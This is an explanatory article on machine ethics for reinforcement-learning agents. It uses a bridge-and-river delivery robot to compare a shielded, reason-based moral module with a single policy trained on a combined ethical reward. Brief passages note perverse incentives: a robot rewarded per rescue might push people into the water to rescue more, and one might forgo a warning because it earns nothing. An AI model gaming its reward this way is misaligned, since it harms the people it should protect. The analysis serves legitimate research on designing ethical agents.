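# Separating an agent's task policy from its moral decisions: designs, limits and consequences

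## What does it mean to separate an agent's task from its moral decisions?

Machine ethics studies how to get autonomous machines to behave ethically. One design in this field splits a learning agent into two parts. A task policy, learned by trial and error, picks the actions that get the assigned job done. A separate moral module determines which actions are morally required, permitted or forbidden. Researchers who favour the split hope that engineers can change either part without changing the other, and that anyone who objects to what a machine did will know where to look for the cause. How far the split achieves this depends a good deal on what "separate" means, and people use the word in several ways.

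### A robot, a bridge and a river

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) explores the problem in a small grid world with two shores, separated by water and joined by one narrow bridge. A robot starts somewhere on the northern shore and must carry a package to a given square on the southern shore as fast as it can. At each step it can move one square in any of the four directions, stand idle, or pull a person out of a neighbouring water square. People wander about and occasionally fall off the bridge. If the robot moves onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, that person falls in too. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot rescues them.

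Without the people, the delivery task is ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards what to do. Dargasz (2025) formalizes the task in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis that includes a working simulation of the bridge world. A state, *s*, describes the world at one moment; with nobody around, it only has to contain the robot's position. An action, *a*, is one of the robot's moves. After each move, the world passes into a new state, *s′*, with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the robot receives a reward, *r*, of 1 if the move brought it to the delivery point and 0 otherwise.

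A reward of 1 at the end of the trip gives the robot no reason to hurry. Discounting does. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step that passes before it arrives, so that the quantity to maximise, the return, is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward for the very next move. Dargasz suggests γ = 0.99. A robot that delivers on its tenth move from now then has a return of 0.99⁹, about 0.914. If it delivers on the eleventh, the return is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904.

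A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from wherever the robot happens to be. Many methods find such a policy by estimating action values, or Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The estimates start out as arbitrary numbers, and after every move the learning algorithm corrects the one it has just tested:

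*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which consists of the reward that actually came in plus the discounted value of the best action, *a′*, in the new state. The learning rate, α, fixes how much of that gap to close. During training the robot also makes some moves at random, since otherwise it would never find out that an action with a poor estimate is in fact a good one. Once the estimates are accurate the policy is simple: in every state, take the action with the highest Q-value. (Where there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network computes the estimates, and the method goes by the name of deep Q-learning.)

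Suppose a person is back on the bridge, in the square directly ahead of the robot, with ten moves left to the delivery point. Walking on has a Q-value of 0.914, while idling for one step and then walking on has a Q-value of 0.904. The task policy therefore selects walking on, and the robot knocks the person into the river, even though nothing went wrong in training. The state doesn't include the person and the reward doesn't include the drowning, so the difference between the Q-values accounts for neither.

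### Two kinds of duty

The robot in the bridge world has a moral constraint and a moral goal. The constraint is a duty to avoid something while doing its job, in this case pushing anyone off the bridge. The goal is a duty to bring something about, in this case rescuing somebody from the river, and pursuing it may interrupt the job.

A constraint lets the agent continue its task, while a goal leaves much less room for it. In one of Dargasz's examples, the robot stands right next to a person on the bridge, and a step down would cause a collision. The constraint rules out that move, and the task policy can still choose among the other five by their Q-values. At worst the package arrives late. Dargasz argues that a robot with a duty to rescue, by contrast, ought to make its best effort, and that sooner is better than later. On that reading, the only right move in each state is the next step of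 the best rescue, so the package has to wait. Something other than the task policy has to supply that step, because Q-values for delivering packages contain no information about how to reach a person in the water.

A robot that never moves also fulfills the duty not to harm without fulfilling the duty to rescue, since it will never push anyone off a bridge but will let everyone in the river drown.

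Dargasz tries to turn the goal into a constraint, "let nobody drown", by counting each time a person gets pushed and each time a person drowns, with an upper limit on each total. Limits of zero forbid both outcomes. But if someone on the bridge is blocking the only way to someone in the water, those limits may make every available action impermissible. A designer can loosen the limit on drowning, though Dargasz doubts that "constraint" is still the right word for a duty that makes the robot drop one task and take up another.

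No such constraint can capture a variant in which people in the water cannot get out but do not drown. The robot still ought to fetch them, but there is no particular moment at which it has definitely failed to. Computer scientists call this a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. The distinction between liveness and safety does not exactly match the one between goals and constraints. Rescue before a deadline is formally a safety property, since anyone can see when the deadline has passed, but the robot must still pursue it as a goal.

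### Labels and shields

To apply either duty, a moral module needs a description of the world in morally relevant terms. A list of coordinates is poorly suited to this, so Baum and colleagues attach labels to states. A label is a statement that is true or false in a given state. The bridge world has two labels, *B* for "there is a person on the bridge" and *D* for "there is a person drowning." A labelling function takes a state and returns the labels that are true in it. For example, it returns {*B*, *D*} when one person is on the bridge and another is drowning in the river. Duties attach to these labels, which reduces a very large number of arrangements of robot and people to four cases (neither label, *B* alone, *D* alone, or both).

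The label *B* doesn't show which square the person occupies, so it isn't enough on its own to determine which move would cause a collision. Someone also has to write or train the labelling function.

A shield enforces a prohibition by filtering an agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops the idea for learning agents, with the aim of safety rather than morality. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from at every step, or after the learner, where it checks each chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. To keep interference to a minimum in both designs, the shield should block an action only if it could endanger safety, and leave the learner free to follow any safe policy.

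Engineers compute such a shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the environment responds to actions. Alshiekh and colleagues explain why the model is needed with the example of a car heading for a cliff. Forbidding the last metre is useless because the car has to start braking long before it gets there. The shield must keep the car out of every state from which the fall is unavoidable, and identifying those states requires some model of how cars brake. The delivery robot hardly needs such a model because it can stop dead in any square, but a real robot with a heavy load would.

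Shields suit moral constraints better than moral goals. To make an agent pursue a goal such as rescuing someone, a shield would have to block every action that doesn't further the rescue, so its designer would have to build the rescue plan into it. Baum and colleagues treat rescue this way in their 2024 design, and they assume that someone has specified, for every state, which first moves count as rescuing. Dargasz's later reason-based agent uses a shield for constraints and hands control to a separately trained rescue network for goals.

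The idea of giving morality a component of its own is older than shielding. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) recounts that machine ethics grew quickly after a 2006 workshop at AAAI, a long-running artificial intelligence conference. Three years later, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described a prototype for armed military robots, named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The prototype sat between the robot's controller and its weapons. It allowed a strike only if no prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applied, some rule required the strike, and the expected collateral damage stayed within a limit. In one simulation, a drone's controller ordered an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed it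 because the rules protected the cemetery as a cultural landmark. Even a rule that required a strike could only let through one that the controller had already proposed, so the governor could not initiate an action such as a rescue. Arkin told the website Robohub that the architecture was supposed to be general and that the group was already using a version for health care in its research. Arkin could not tell the science writer Paul Hyman whether the US Defense Department would ever adopt the military version. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) traces later work from robots that simulate the outcomes of their actions before acting to recent governors that combine learned components with symbolic rules. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes one of these for robot arms. Within reinforcement learning, though, most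 of the articles that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed changed the reward or the policy itself rather than adding a separate moral component.

### Four senses of separation

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue for separating an agent's task policy from its moral decisions. They object to agents that combine both in one learned function, because nobody can see the grounds for such an agent's decisions, the people affected have no definite point at which to contest them, and every safety check has to cover the whole function. With two parts, they argue, people can revise the moral part while the task part independently becomes more capable.

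An agent's task and its moral decisions can be separate in how people specify them, how they train them, how the parts run, or how anyone explains the result, and an agent can have one kind of separation without another. For example, engineers can write the safety rule for the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues without examining the learner's internals, as its designers intended. But the shield is active during training as well as afterwards, so the learner only ever experiences an environment that includes the shield.

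An agent's task and its moral decisions are separate in specification if people can write and change the norms independently of the task. Full separation would require that changing a norm leaves the task policy's rewards, action set and networks unchanged, and that changing the task, such as the delivery address, leaves the norms unchanged. If a city decides that its robots should put rescuing people ahead of not pushing them, rules over *B* and *D* need only a one-line change. If the city then wants special care for children, somebody has to do the engineering work of extending the labelling function, because neither label distinguishes a child from an adult. A single combined reward separates task and norms less well. Dargasz gives a plausible-looking one with +1 for delivering the package, +1 when everyone has been rescued and −1 for pushing a person into the water. Changing the last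 number also changes the rate at which pushing people trades against delivering packages.

Separate training means that neither part needs the other while it learns. If the separation is complete, a developer can train the task policy without a moral module, attach the module afterwards, and get a robot that delivers as well within the rules as one that had the module from the start. Experiments with the bridge world give reason to doubt this, since constraints change what the task policy has to learn. The moral module should also turn out the same whichever task policy it learned alongside. In the reason-based agent, the module learns from a moral judge, a person or program that corrects the robot case by case and gives the reason. If the robot's deliveries all stay on the northern shore, the judge has no occasion to correct it about the bridge, so even in this design the robot's task affects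 what the module learns.

When the agent runs, separation means that each part decides without the other's information, though both may observe the world. The moral module's verdict on a given state should be the same wherever the package is going, and the task policy should never need to read the moral labels. Only the verdict should pass between them, as either a list of permitted actions or an order to give way to a rescue. Jahn and colleagues ask for a looser separation, in which the moral module sends the permitted kinds of action and can add its justification, and the task part may use its own forecast of the effects to choose among them.

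Strict separation can make an agent worse at its task. Dargasz's simulation allows up to three bridges. Suppose there are two, and a person is lingering on the nearer one. A robot whose task policy receives only the robot's position will walk to the near bridge and wait until the way is clear. If the policy also receives people's positions, it can learn to take the far bridge. Neither robot pushes anyone, but the first, which is more fully separated, may well be slower. A fair test of separate running therefore has to count lost deliveries as well as broken rules.

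For explanation, full separation would mean tracing every decision to one part, which is difficult even for a simple move. When the robot waiting at the edge of the bridge steps left, the shield has ruled out the step down onto the bridge and the task policy has chosen left from the remaining moves. A workable standard is that the task explains the move if the task policy would have made it without the shield. Otherwise the moral module explains it, and an engineer should be able to read off the label and the duty responsible. The engineer can test this by switching the shield off and putting the robot back in the same state, but the test is reliable only if the task policy learned without the shield. A policy that trained with the shield on, and that receives people's positions, may have learned to keep away from the bridge while anyone is crossing because the shield kept blocking its way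 there. If so, the robot will still keep away with the shield off, and the engineer will wrongly attribute its caution to the task rather than the moral module.

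## How does a moral module reach a decision and enforce it?

At every step of the robot's trip, the reason-based agent's moral module derives a set of duties from the labels that are true in the current state, then uses those duties to limit the robot's next move. Baum and colleagues described this procedure in 2024 and left testing it for later. Dargasz then revised it, programmed it and ran it in the bridge world.

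The module has a reasoning unit that works with explicit rules and two neural networks that translate duties into moves. The rescue network picks moves to get people out of the water. The bridge-guarding network estimates which moves would push somebody in.

### Rules with exceptions

The reasoning unit works on a reason theory, which consists of a set of rules and a priority order over them. The order may be partial, so some pairs of rules can lack a ranking. Each rule links a morally relevant fact to a duty. A robot that has learned everything it needs for the bridge world has two rules:

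- The bridge rule, *B* → *C*. If there is a person on the bridge, do not push anyone into the water.
- The rescue rule, *D* → *R*. If there is a person drowning, rescue them.

The arrow stands for a default rule, whose conclusion holds unless something else the robot accepts blocks it. If the arrow had its ordinary logical meaning, a robot facing both facts would have to accept both duties. When it couldn't carry out both, its beliefs would contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

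The logic of such rules comes from Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), which uses it to explain how reasons combine to support a conclusion. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. If neither default has priority, a reasoner can consistently conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't. If the Quaker default has priority, the reasoner can conclude only that he was a pacifist.

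To find out which conclusions a reasoner can consistently hold, Horty tests sets of rules. Call the set under test *S*, and let *W* be the background information, meaning everything the robot takes as given in the current state. A rule is binding relative to *S* if

- *W* and the conclusions of the rules in *S* together imply the rule's premise,
- they do not imply the opposite of its conclusion, and
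- no higher-priority rule applies whose conclusion, given *W*, excludes this one's.

The set *S* passes if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Horty calls such a set a "proper scenario". A reasoner who accepts it has no reason to drop any of its rules or add another.

For the robot, *W* starts with the labels that are true in the current state. Dargasz adds general knowledge that holds in every state, such as the fact that a drowning person is a person in need. *W* must also include any conflicts between duties, which the robot has to work out again in each state because they depend on where everyone is standing.

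### When do two duties clash?

The robot works out which of its six possible next moves would comply with each duty that its rules might impose. If two duties have no such move in common, they conflict, and the robot adds to *W* the statement that it cannot fulfill both.

A constraint usually permits several moves. *C*, for example, permits every move that the bridge-guarding network rates as safe. A goal permits exactly one move, which for *R*, the duty to rescue as quickly as possible, is the one that the rescue network picks.

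The test looks only one move ahead, so a person who will be in the robot's way three squares further on does not yet produce a conflict. But idling for a single step counts as failing to rescue, however long the person in the water can stay afloat. Much of the conflict in the bridge world therefore comes from how Dargasz words the rescue duty. If the duty were to rescue people before they drown, the robot could sometimes wait for the bridge to clear and fulfill both duties.

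Dargasz points out that under that wording, it no longer matters whether help comes sooner or later, and the robot would have no reason to fetch somebody who is stuck in the water but not drowning. Dargasz suggests teaching the robot both versions of the duty, with rescuing people before they drown ranked first, not pushing anyone second, and rescuing people as quickly as possible third. The robot would then wait at the bridge whenever it had time. However, it would need a way to tell how much time it had, which the programmed version lacks.

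### From duties to a move

Once the robot has settled on a proper scenario, what happens next depends on whether the scenario contains a moral goal.

If it does, the goal's own network, not the task policy, chooses the move. Dargasz trained the rescue network with the same deep Q-learning method as the task policy but with a different reward, which the network receives when the last person is out of the water. Dargasz expects that a robot rewarded for each person rescued would learn to push people in so that it could rescue more of them.

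If the scenario contains only constraints, the task policy still chooses the moves, but a shield restricts which ones it can choose. The shield is the intersection of the safe sets, so it allows only moves that are safe with respect to every constraint in the scenario. In Dargasz's program, the task policy ranks all the moves by how well they serve the delivery, and the robot makes the highest-ranked move that the shield allows. In the later design of Jahn and colleagues, a separate component called the guard checks the moves and can also ask for a new decision or propose an alternative. When no duties are in force, the robot makes the move that the task policy ranks first.

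The safe set for *C* comes from the bridge-guarding network, which Dargasz rewarded for finding the move that would push somebody into the water. The network is a contextual bandit, a learner that sees a situation, makes one choice and immediately gets its reward. Its estimate for each move serves as a measure of risk, and the shield blocks any move with an estimate above 0.8. This method assumes that at most one move in any state is dangerous. That assumption would fail if the robot had one person in front of it on the bridge and another behind it, but no such state came up in the experiments.

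The robot does not apply the shield while it is pursuing a goal, even if the scenario also contains constraints. Dargasz proves that this does no harm, because the goal network's move always complies with every other duty in the selected scenario. For a proof by contradiction, let *a* be the rescue network's move, the only move that complies with *R*, and suppose that another duty in the scenario excludes *a*. Then no move complies with both duties. The conflict test would have detected this, so *W* would contain the statement that the robot cannot fulfill both. Given that statement, each duty implies that the other doesn't hold, so neither rule is binding and the set fails Horty's test. The robot therefore could not have selected it, since it selects only sets that pass.

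The proof requires the rescue network to pick one definite move in each state. It also relies on the networks' classifications of which moves comply with which duties. If the bridge-guarding network badly underestimates a risk, the conflict test misses the clash, and the robot could knock somebody into the river with a move that the module classifies as complying with both duties. The proof therefore guarantees that the parts of the module agree with one another, but not that the robot will avoid pushing anyone. It also covers only the duties in the selected scenario, so the robot may violate a duty left out of that scenario.

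Dargasz defines conflict only for pairs of duties, so the test can miss a conflict when a scenario contains constraints and no goal. Suppose one constraint allows only left and right, a second only right and idle, and a third only left and idle. Every pair has a move in common, so the test finds no conflict, but no move satisfies all three and the shield blocks everything. Baum and colleagues avoid this by testing every group of duties. The two tests give the same result in the bridge world, which has only two duties.

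### The dilemma, step by step

Suppose the robot is directly above a person on the bridge. Another person is in the water, and the quickest way to reach them is down, across the bridge. The robot has learned both rules but has no ranking between them.

Both labels are true, so both rules apply. The rescue network picks "down". Dargasz lists the bridge-guarding network's estimates for 30 states in which the robot is directly above somebody on the bridge. The estimate for "down" is at least 0.99 in all of them, and no other move's estimate exceeds 0.04. The safe moves are therefore left, right, up, pull out and idle. The two duties have no move in common, so *W* becomes {*B*, *D*, not both *C* and *R*}.

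Two rules give four sets to test. The table shows the result for each, first without a ranking and then with the rescue rule ranked above the bridge rule.

| Rules in the set | No ranking | Rescue rule ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails, because the rules apply and nothing excludes them | Fails, because the rescue rule applies and nothing excludes it |
| Bridge rule | Passes | Fails, because the rescue rule defeats it |
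| Rescue rule | Passes | Passes |
| Both | Fails, because *W* excludes having both duties | Fails for the same reason |

Without a ranking, two sets pass, and the robot picks one at random. Dargasz compares failing to choose with the plight of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A more cautious, or sceptical, reasoner might accept only what all the passing sets have in common, but in this state the robot would then know only that it had to fulfill one duty or the other. *A logic for default deontic reasoning (2025)* argues more generally that anyone who reasons with norms has to commit to one consistent set, because a sceptic would throw out workable obligations too early.

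If the robot picks the bridge rule, the shield blocks "down" and the task policy chooses from the other five moves. In Dargasz's account, the robot goes left, towards the delivery point. This keeps the person on the bridge safe but leaves the person in the water without help.

The moral judge is a function that takes the state, its labels and the robot's move. If the move was acceptable, it returns nothing. Otherwise, it returns the duty the robot should have fulfilled and the fact that was the reason for that duty. A judge that puts rescue first returns (*R*, *D*), meaning that the robot should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The robot checks whether it already has the rule *D* → *R*. It does, so it only has to rank that rule above every rule in the set it was acting on, which here contained only the bridge rule.

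The next time the robot is in this position, only the rescue rule passes the test. The rescue network takes over and moves the robot down, and the person on the bridge falls into the river.

### Learning from corrections

The robot starts with no rules, and the judge's corrections supply both the rules and their order. When an untaught robot first pushes somebody off the bridge, the judge returns (*C*, *B*) and the robot gains the bridge rule. The robot wasn't acting on any rule at the time, so it has no other rule to rank the new one against.

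One correction can settle several rankings at once. Dargasz imagines a river into which both people and animals fall. The robot has a rule for rescuing any living being, one for rescuing persons and one for rescuing animals. An animal is drowning nearby, and a person farther away in another direction. Going to the animal first is probably the quickest way to get everyone out, so it fits both the general rule and the animal rule but conflicts with the rule for persons. If the robot heads for the animal and the judge objects that it should have rescued the person, the robot ranks the rule for persons above the other two. The general rule still covers any creature that has no rule of its own.

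Baum and colleagues like this kind of feedback because people already give it. When somebody behaves badly, bystanders tend to say what the person should have done and why, without having to write out a moral theory first. In the experiments, however, the judge (a role Jahn and colleagues call the moral advisor) was a program with its own fixed reason theory, so nobody has yet shown in the bridge world that people can teach the robot this way. Dargasz's robot ignores a correction if it had already recognised the duty. It sometimes gets such corrections because the judge and the networks classify different moves as fulfilling a duty.

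When the robot updates its order, it ranks the judge's reason above every rule it was acting on, even if the duties didn't clash. Suppose a robot has learned only the bridge rule. One person is crossing the bridge, and another is drowning just off the northern shore, where the robot could reach them without going near the bridge. The robot carries on with its delivery, and the judge returns (*R*, *D*). The robot correctly gains the rescue rule, but it also ranks that rule above the bridge rule, although it hasn't yet had to choose between them.

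This is harmless if the judge wants rescue to come first. A judge who wants the opposite will object the first time the robot pushes somebody off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and the robot will then rank the bridge rule above the rescue rule. The published algorithm never deletes a ranking, so each rule would now outrank the other. In the next dilemma, each would defeat the other, no set containing either rule would pass the test, and the robot would have no usable verdict. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for future work, but the judge in this example is consistent. Recording a ranking only when the conflict test has found a clash would probably prevent the problem. Dargasz's experiments were unlikely to expose it, because the judge in all of them put rescue first.

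A correction can add a rule to the reason theory but can't train the robot to carry out the corresponding duty. Dargasz trained the networks for rescuing and for guarding the bridge before the judge gave any feedback, so the designer had to know in advance which duties the robot would learn. Dargasz acknowledges that this conflicts with the idea of a robot that learns new reasons over time, and proposes that a future version create and train a network whenever a correction introduces a new duty.

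### A test over 1,000 episodes

Dargasz tested the complete agent on a map of seven by seven squares with a single bridge. One person crosses the bridge. Another walks along the southern shore and always falls in at a dangerous spot. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps, but the robot cannot observe how long they have been there.

The rescue network and the task policy each trained for 3,000 episodes, and the bridge-guarding network trained for 30,000 one-step episodes. The judge then corrected the robot for 100 episodes, and by the end the robot had both rules, with rescue ranked first.

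Dargasz then tested the robot in particular states. When someone was in front of it on the bridge and nobody was in the water, it waited for the person to take a step before continuing. When someone was in the water and the bridge was clear, it pulled them out. In the dilemma, it treated the rescue rule as binding and dropped the bridge rule.

The robot made its delivery in all 1,000 test episodes. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot collected 631 rewards for rescues. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times and detected 44 conflicts between its duties.

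Dargasz concludes that the robot carried out a rescue every time one was needed and pushed somebody only when its duties conflicted. Matching totals don't quite prove either claim, partly because an episode can include more than one rescue reward. In another of Dargasz's tests, the robot collected 417 of these rewards in 396 episodes. But the claim about pushing has further support. Dargasz lists all 50 states in which the bridge-guarding network's estimate for some move exceeded the shield's limit of 0.8. In each state, that move would take the robot onto a square where somebody is standing, so the shield blocked every collision and no other moves.

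The estimate was above 0.97 in 47 of those states, but in the other three it was between 0.81 and 0.85, only just over the limit. A limit of 0.85 would have seemed just as reasonable beforehand, but it would have allowed three kinds of collision.

The robot was trained and tested on the same small map, where people walk along fixed paths. The result is therefore good evidence that the parts work together as Dargasz intended, but much weaker evidence of how the robot would perform among real pedestrians.

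It also leaves open whether the robot should have pushed those 44 people. The robot did so because the judge had taught it to put rescue first, not because it malfunctioned. Dargasz defends that order by arguing that the judge doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat, or how likely a collision is to knock somebody in. On this map, though, the robot could have waited a step for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time. A single-policy agent that Dargasz trained there learned to do that. The reason-based agent can't, because it counts any delay as a failure to rescue, and its ranking ignores how much harm a delay would do.

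## Why not train one policy on both the task and the morals?

A robot can also learn its job and its duties together, from one reward based on packages, rescues and collisions. Such a single-policy agent has one network and no moral module. Dargasz trained one in the bridge world to compare it with the reason-based agent. The single-policy agent delivered every package and never pushed anyone off the bridge, whereas the reason-based agent pushed people off 44 times in 1,000 episodes. Anyone who wants a separate moral module therefore has to explain what is wrong with a single policy that behaves this well.

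### The flattening problem

Jahn and colleagues argue that an agent faces several kinds of question about what it ought to do, and that a single policy compresses the answers into one function from situations to actions. They call this the flattening problem. In their example, an AI therapy assistant has to work out both what would help a patient and what it may disclose about them. They think training on several rewards at once doesn't help, because the rewards are still combined into one target.

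There are four objections to training one policy on both the task and the morals. The first is opacity, meaning that the grounds for its decisions are hidden. The second is a contestability deficit, meaning that people can't contest those decisions. The third is the verification challenge, meaning that safety checks must cover everything. The fourth is brittleness, meaning that norms that exist only implicitly in the policy tend to fail in situations unlike the training ones.

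They argue for all four without testing any of them. They work through imagined conversations with the therapy assistant and leave measurements for later, including how much a moral module reduces task performance.

Dargasz's experiments give mixed evidence on opacity and brittleness. Dargasz could assess the single-policy agent only by counting its rewards and watching what it did, and can say only what probably caused its choices. An observer can look up the rule the reason-based agent acted on, but the network that then picks its rescue moves is just as hard to read. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fall into the river, both agents missed most of the rescues. The single-policy agent improved only after it had a new weight and new training, and the reason-based agent failed because its rescue network kept heading for the old spot.

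The complaint that a single reward is hard to contest is supported only by argument. People can ask for a bigger penalty for pushing, but a pedestrian who objects to one collision can't easily tell which number to change, or what else the robot will do differently afterwards.

The objection about verification has a more direct answer, because one method of building a single policy comes with a proof about the whole policy.

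### Ethical embedding

Designers who use moral rewards usually add some to the environment and hope that the agent learns the intended behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) argues that designers should choose rewards that make ethical behaviour in the agent's own interest, and should be able to prove that they do. In a case study, a conversational agent that surveyed the players of a game learned to ask its questions respectfully while still trying to get as much information as possible.

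The method starts from a reward vector, which is a list with one number for each objective. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car coming up to a speed bump. The car gets separate rewards for speed, cost saving and comfort. Braking earns (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1). To compare the two, the car needs weights that say how much each objective matters. A passenger with a bad back who is in no hurry might choose 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The weighted sum for braking is then

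0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1

and the sum for accelerating is 0, so the car should brake. If the passenger swaps the weights on speed and comfort, braking scores 0.25 and accelerating scores 1.8. Once somebody has fixed the weights, each reward vector becomes a single number, and any ordinary reinforcement learning method can learn from it.

In ethical embedding, one entry in the vector is the task reward and the others are moral. The moral entries consist of penalties for breaking a norm and bonuses for doing something praiseworthy. In the bridge world, these are the −1 for pushing somebody into the water and the +1 when everyone is out of it. The robot learns from the sum

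task reward + *w* × (penalty + bonus)

where *w* is the ethical weight. A policy is ethically optimal if no other policy has a higher expected moral return, counting penalties and bonuses together. The designer wants a weight so large that every policy that is optimal for the weighted sum is also ethically optimal. Many weights will do, and Rodríguez Soto's algorithm looks for the smallest, so as to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

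To see what fixes that weight, take a single state. Let *T* and *M* be the task return and moral return of the best ethically optimal policy from there, and let *T′* and *M′* be the returns of a rival policy that does worse morally. The ethical policy comes out ahead if *T* + *wM* is greater than *T′* + *wM′*, which means that

*w* > (*T′* − *T*) / (*M* − *M′*)

The top of the fraction is the task return that the robot gives up by behaving well, and the bottom is the moral return it gains. The weight has to exceed this fraction for every rival policy in every state, so it must exceed the fraction's largest value. Comparing all possible policies would take far too long, so the algorithm first computes a convex hull, which contains only the pairs of returns that are best under some weight. It then picks out the ethically optimal pairs and uses them to calculate the weight.

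### Why the weight rose from 0.53 to 3.56

Dargasz adapted Rodríguez Soto's code to the map with one bridge. The smallest sufficient weight is 0.53 if the robot always starts in the top left corner, but 3.56 if it can start in any state. The weight is higher because in one of those states the robot is one step from the delivery point while people are drowning behind it, and it has to turn back to be ethically optimal.

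A made-up example shows why that takes so much work. Dargasz trained the robots with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose a robot could complete a rescue on its tenth move, which gives a moral return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A robot near the start might deliver on its tenth move if it ignored the person and on its sixteenth if it rescued them first. The rescue then lowers its task return from 0.39 to 0.21, and a weight of just under 0.5 is enough to make up for the loss. A robot beside the delivery point could deliver on its next move, for a task return of 1. If it turns back for the rescue and delivers on its twentieth move instead, its task return is only 0.14, and the weight has to be above 2.2.

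In both cases the rival policy has no moral return, because a delivery ends the episode and a later rescue earns no reward. If the episode continued, the weight would have to be even higher, because the robot could deliver first and still complete the rescue on its twelfth move, which would lower the moral return only from 0.39 to 0.31. That small difference is the denominator of the fraction, so the weight needed to rule out this short delay is nearly 12. Ethical optimality is a strict standard, and enforcing it takes a larger weight as the differences in moral return get smaller.

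The ethical weight controls only how much morals count relative to the task. The designer has to set the trade-off between duties by hand, by choosing the sizes of the penalty and the bonus.

Deschamps and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can also fail to select a reasonable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose three policies have task and moral returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The compromise beats the pure task policy only if *w* is above 1.5, and it beats the pure moral policy only if *w* is below 0.67, so no weight selects it. Ethical embedding avoids this problem because it always seeks the highest moral return, which a large enough weight will select. The problem remains for a designer who would accept a slightly lower moral return.

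Dargasz built a map on which accepting a small delay in a rescue seems sensible. Somebody is stuck in the water but can't drown, and a slightly longer route to them passes the delivery point. Both the single-policy agent and the reason-based agent took the shorter route and left the package for later, so both designs give morals strict priority over the task. When Dargasz put the single-policy agent right next to the delivery point, it even walked around that square, probably because stepping on it would have ended the episode before the rescue.

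### Two robots on the same map

For the main comparison, Dargasz trained the single-policy agent for 30,000 episodes from random starting positions. The thesis gives the ethical weight in training as 3.45, slightly below the calculated 3.56. Strictly, the guarantee then fails in any state that needs a weight above 3.45. The gap may arise because Dargasz estimates the set of possible states by sampling random positions and moves, so two runs could give slightly different weights. It probably made little difference to the result, because the guarantee covers only the optimal policy, which a neural network can only approximate.

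Dargasz then ran each robot for 1,000 test episodes.

| | Single-policy agent | Reason-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 874 | 631 |
| Rescue rewards | 874 | 631 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 0 | 44 |

The single-policy agent made more rescues because people fell in more often while it was still at work. The extra rescues don't show that it is better at rescuing people, since each agent collected as many rescue rewards as there were episodes that called for a rescue. The reason-based agent often delivered its package, which ended the episode, before the person walking along the southern shore reached the dangerous spot. The single-policy agent went to the spot first, waited for the person to fall, pulled them out and then delivered the package.

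This also makes the reason-based agent's record look a little better than it is, because the count leaves out anyone who falls in after the delivery.

At the bridge, the single-policy agent waited for the person in front of it to move on. Dargasz attributes this to the rewards. A push carries a penalty of 1, while a short wait reduces the reward very little. For example, if the agent could complete a rescue on its fifth move, waiting one step would lower the value of that rescue from 0.66 to 0.59.

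The comparison wasn't quite even, since the single-policy agent had 30,000 full-length training episodes and the reason-based agent's task and rescue networks had 6,000 in total. But more training would not have given the reason-based agent an incentive to avoid pushing people off the bridge, because its rescue network gets no penalty for doing so.

### Did the single policy learn the wrong lesson?

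Dargasz thinks the single-policy agent did well by overfitting, that is, by learning peculiarities of the training environment that won't hold elsewhere. The robot can't see how long somebody has been in the water, but over thousands of episodes it could learn from the rewards that there was time to wait, and it also learned where people fall in. The moral judge who taught the reason-based agent to put rescue first knew neither of these things. Dargasz regards this as an advantage in principle, because a priority order that doesn't depend on the details of one map can't overfit to them.

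This describes the robot's habit of standing by the dangerous spot fairly well. If people fell in at random places, the robot would often wait in the wrong one and delay its packages needlessly. A robot on a real river might benefit from knowing where people tend to fall in, as lifeguards do, but it couldn't count on somebody falling there every time. The robot also gets a bonus for pulling people out but nothing if they stay dry, so if it could shout a warning, it would lose a reward by doing so.

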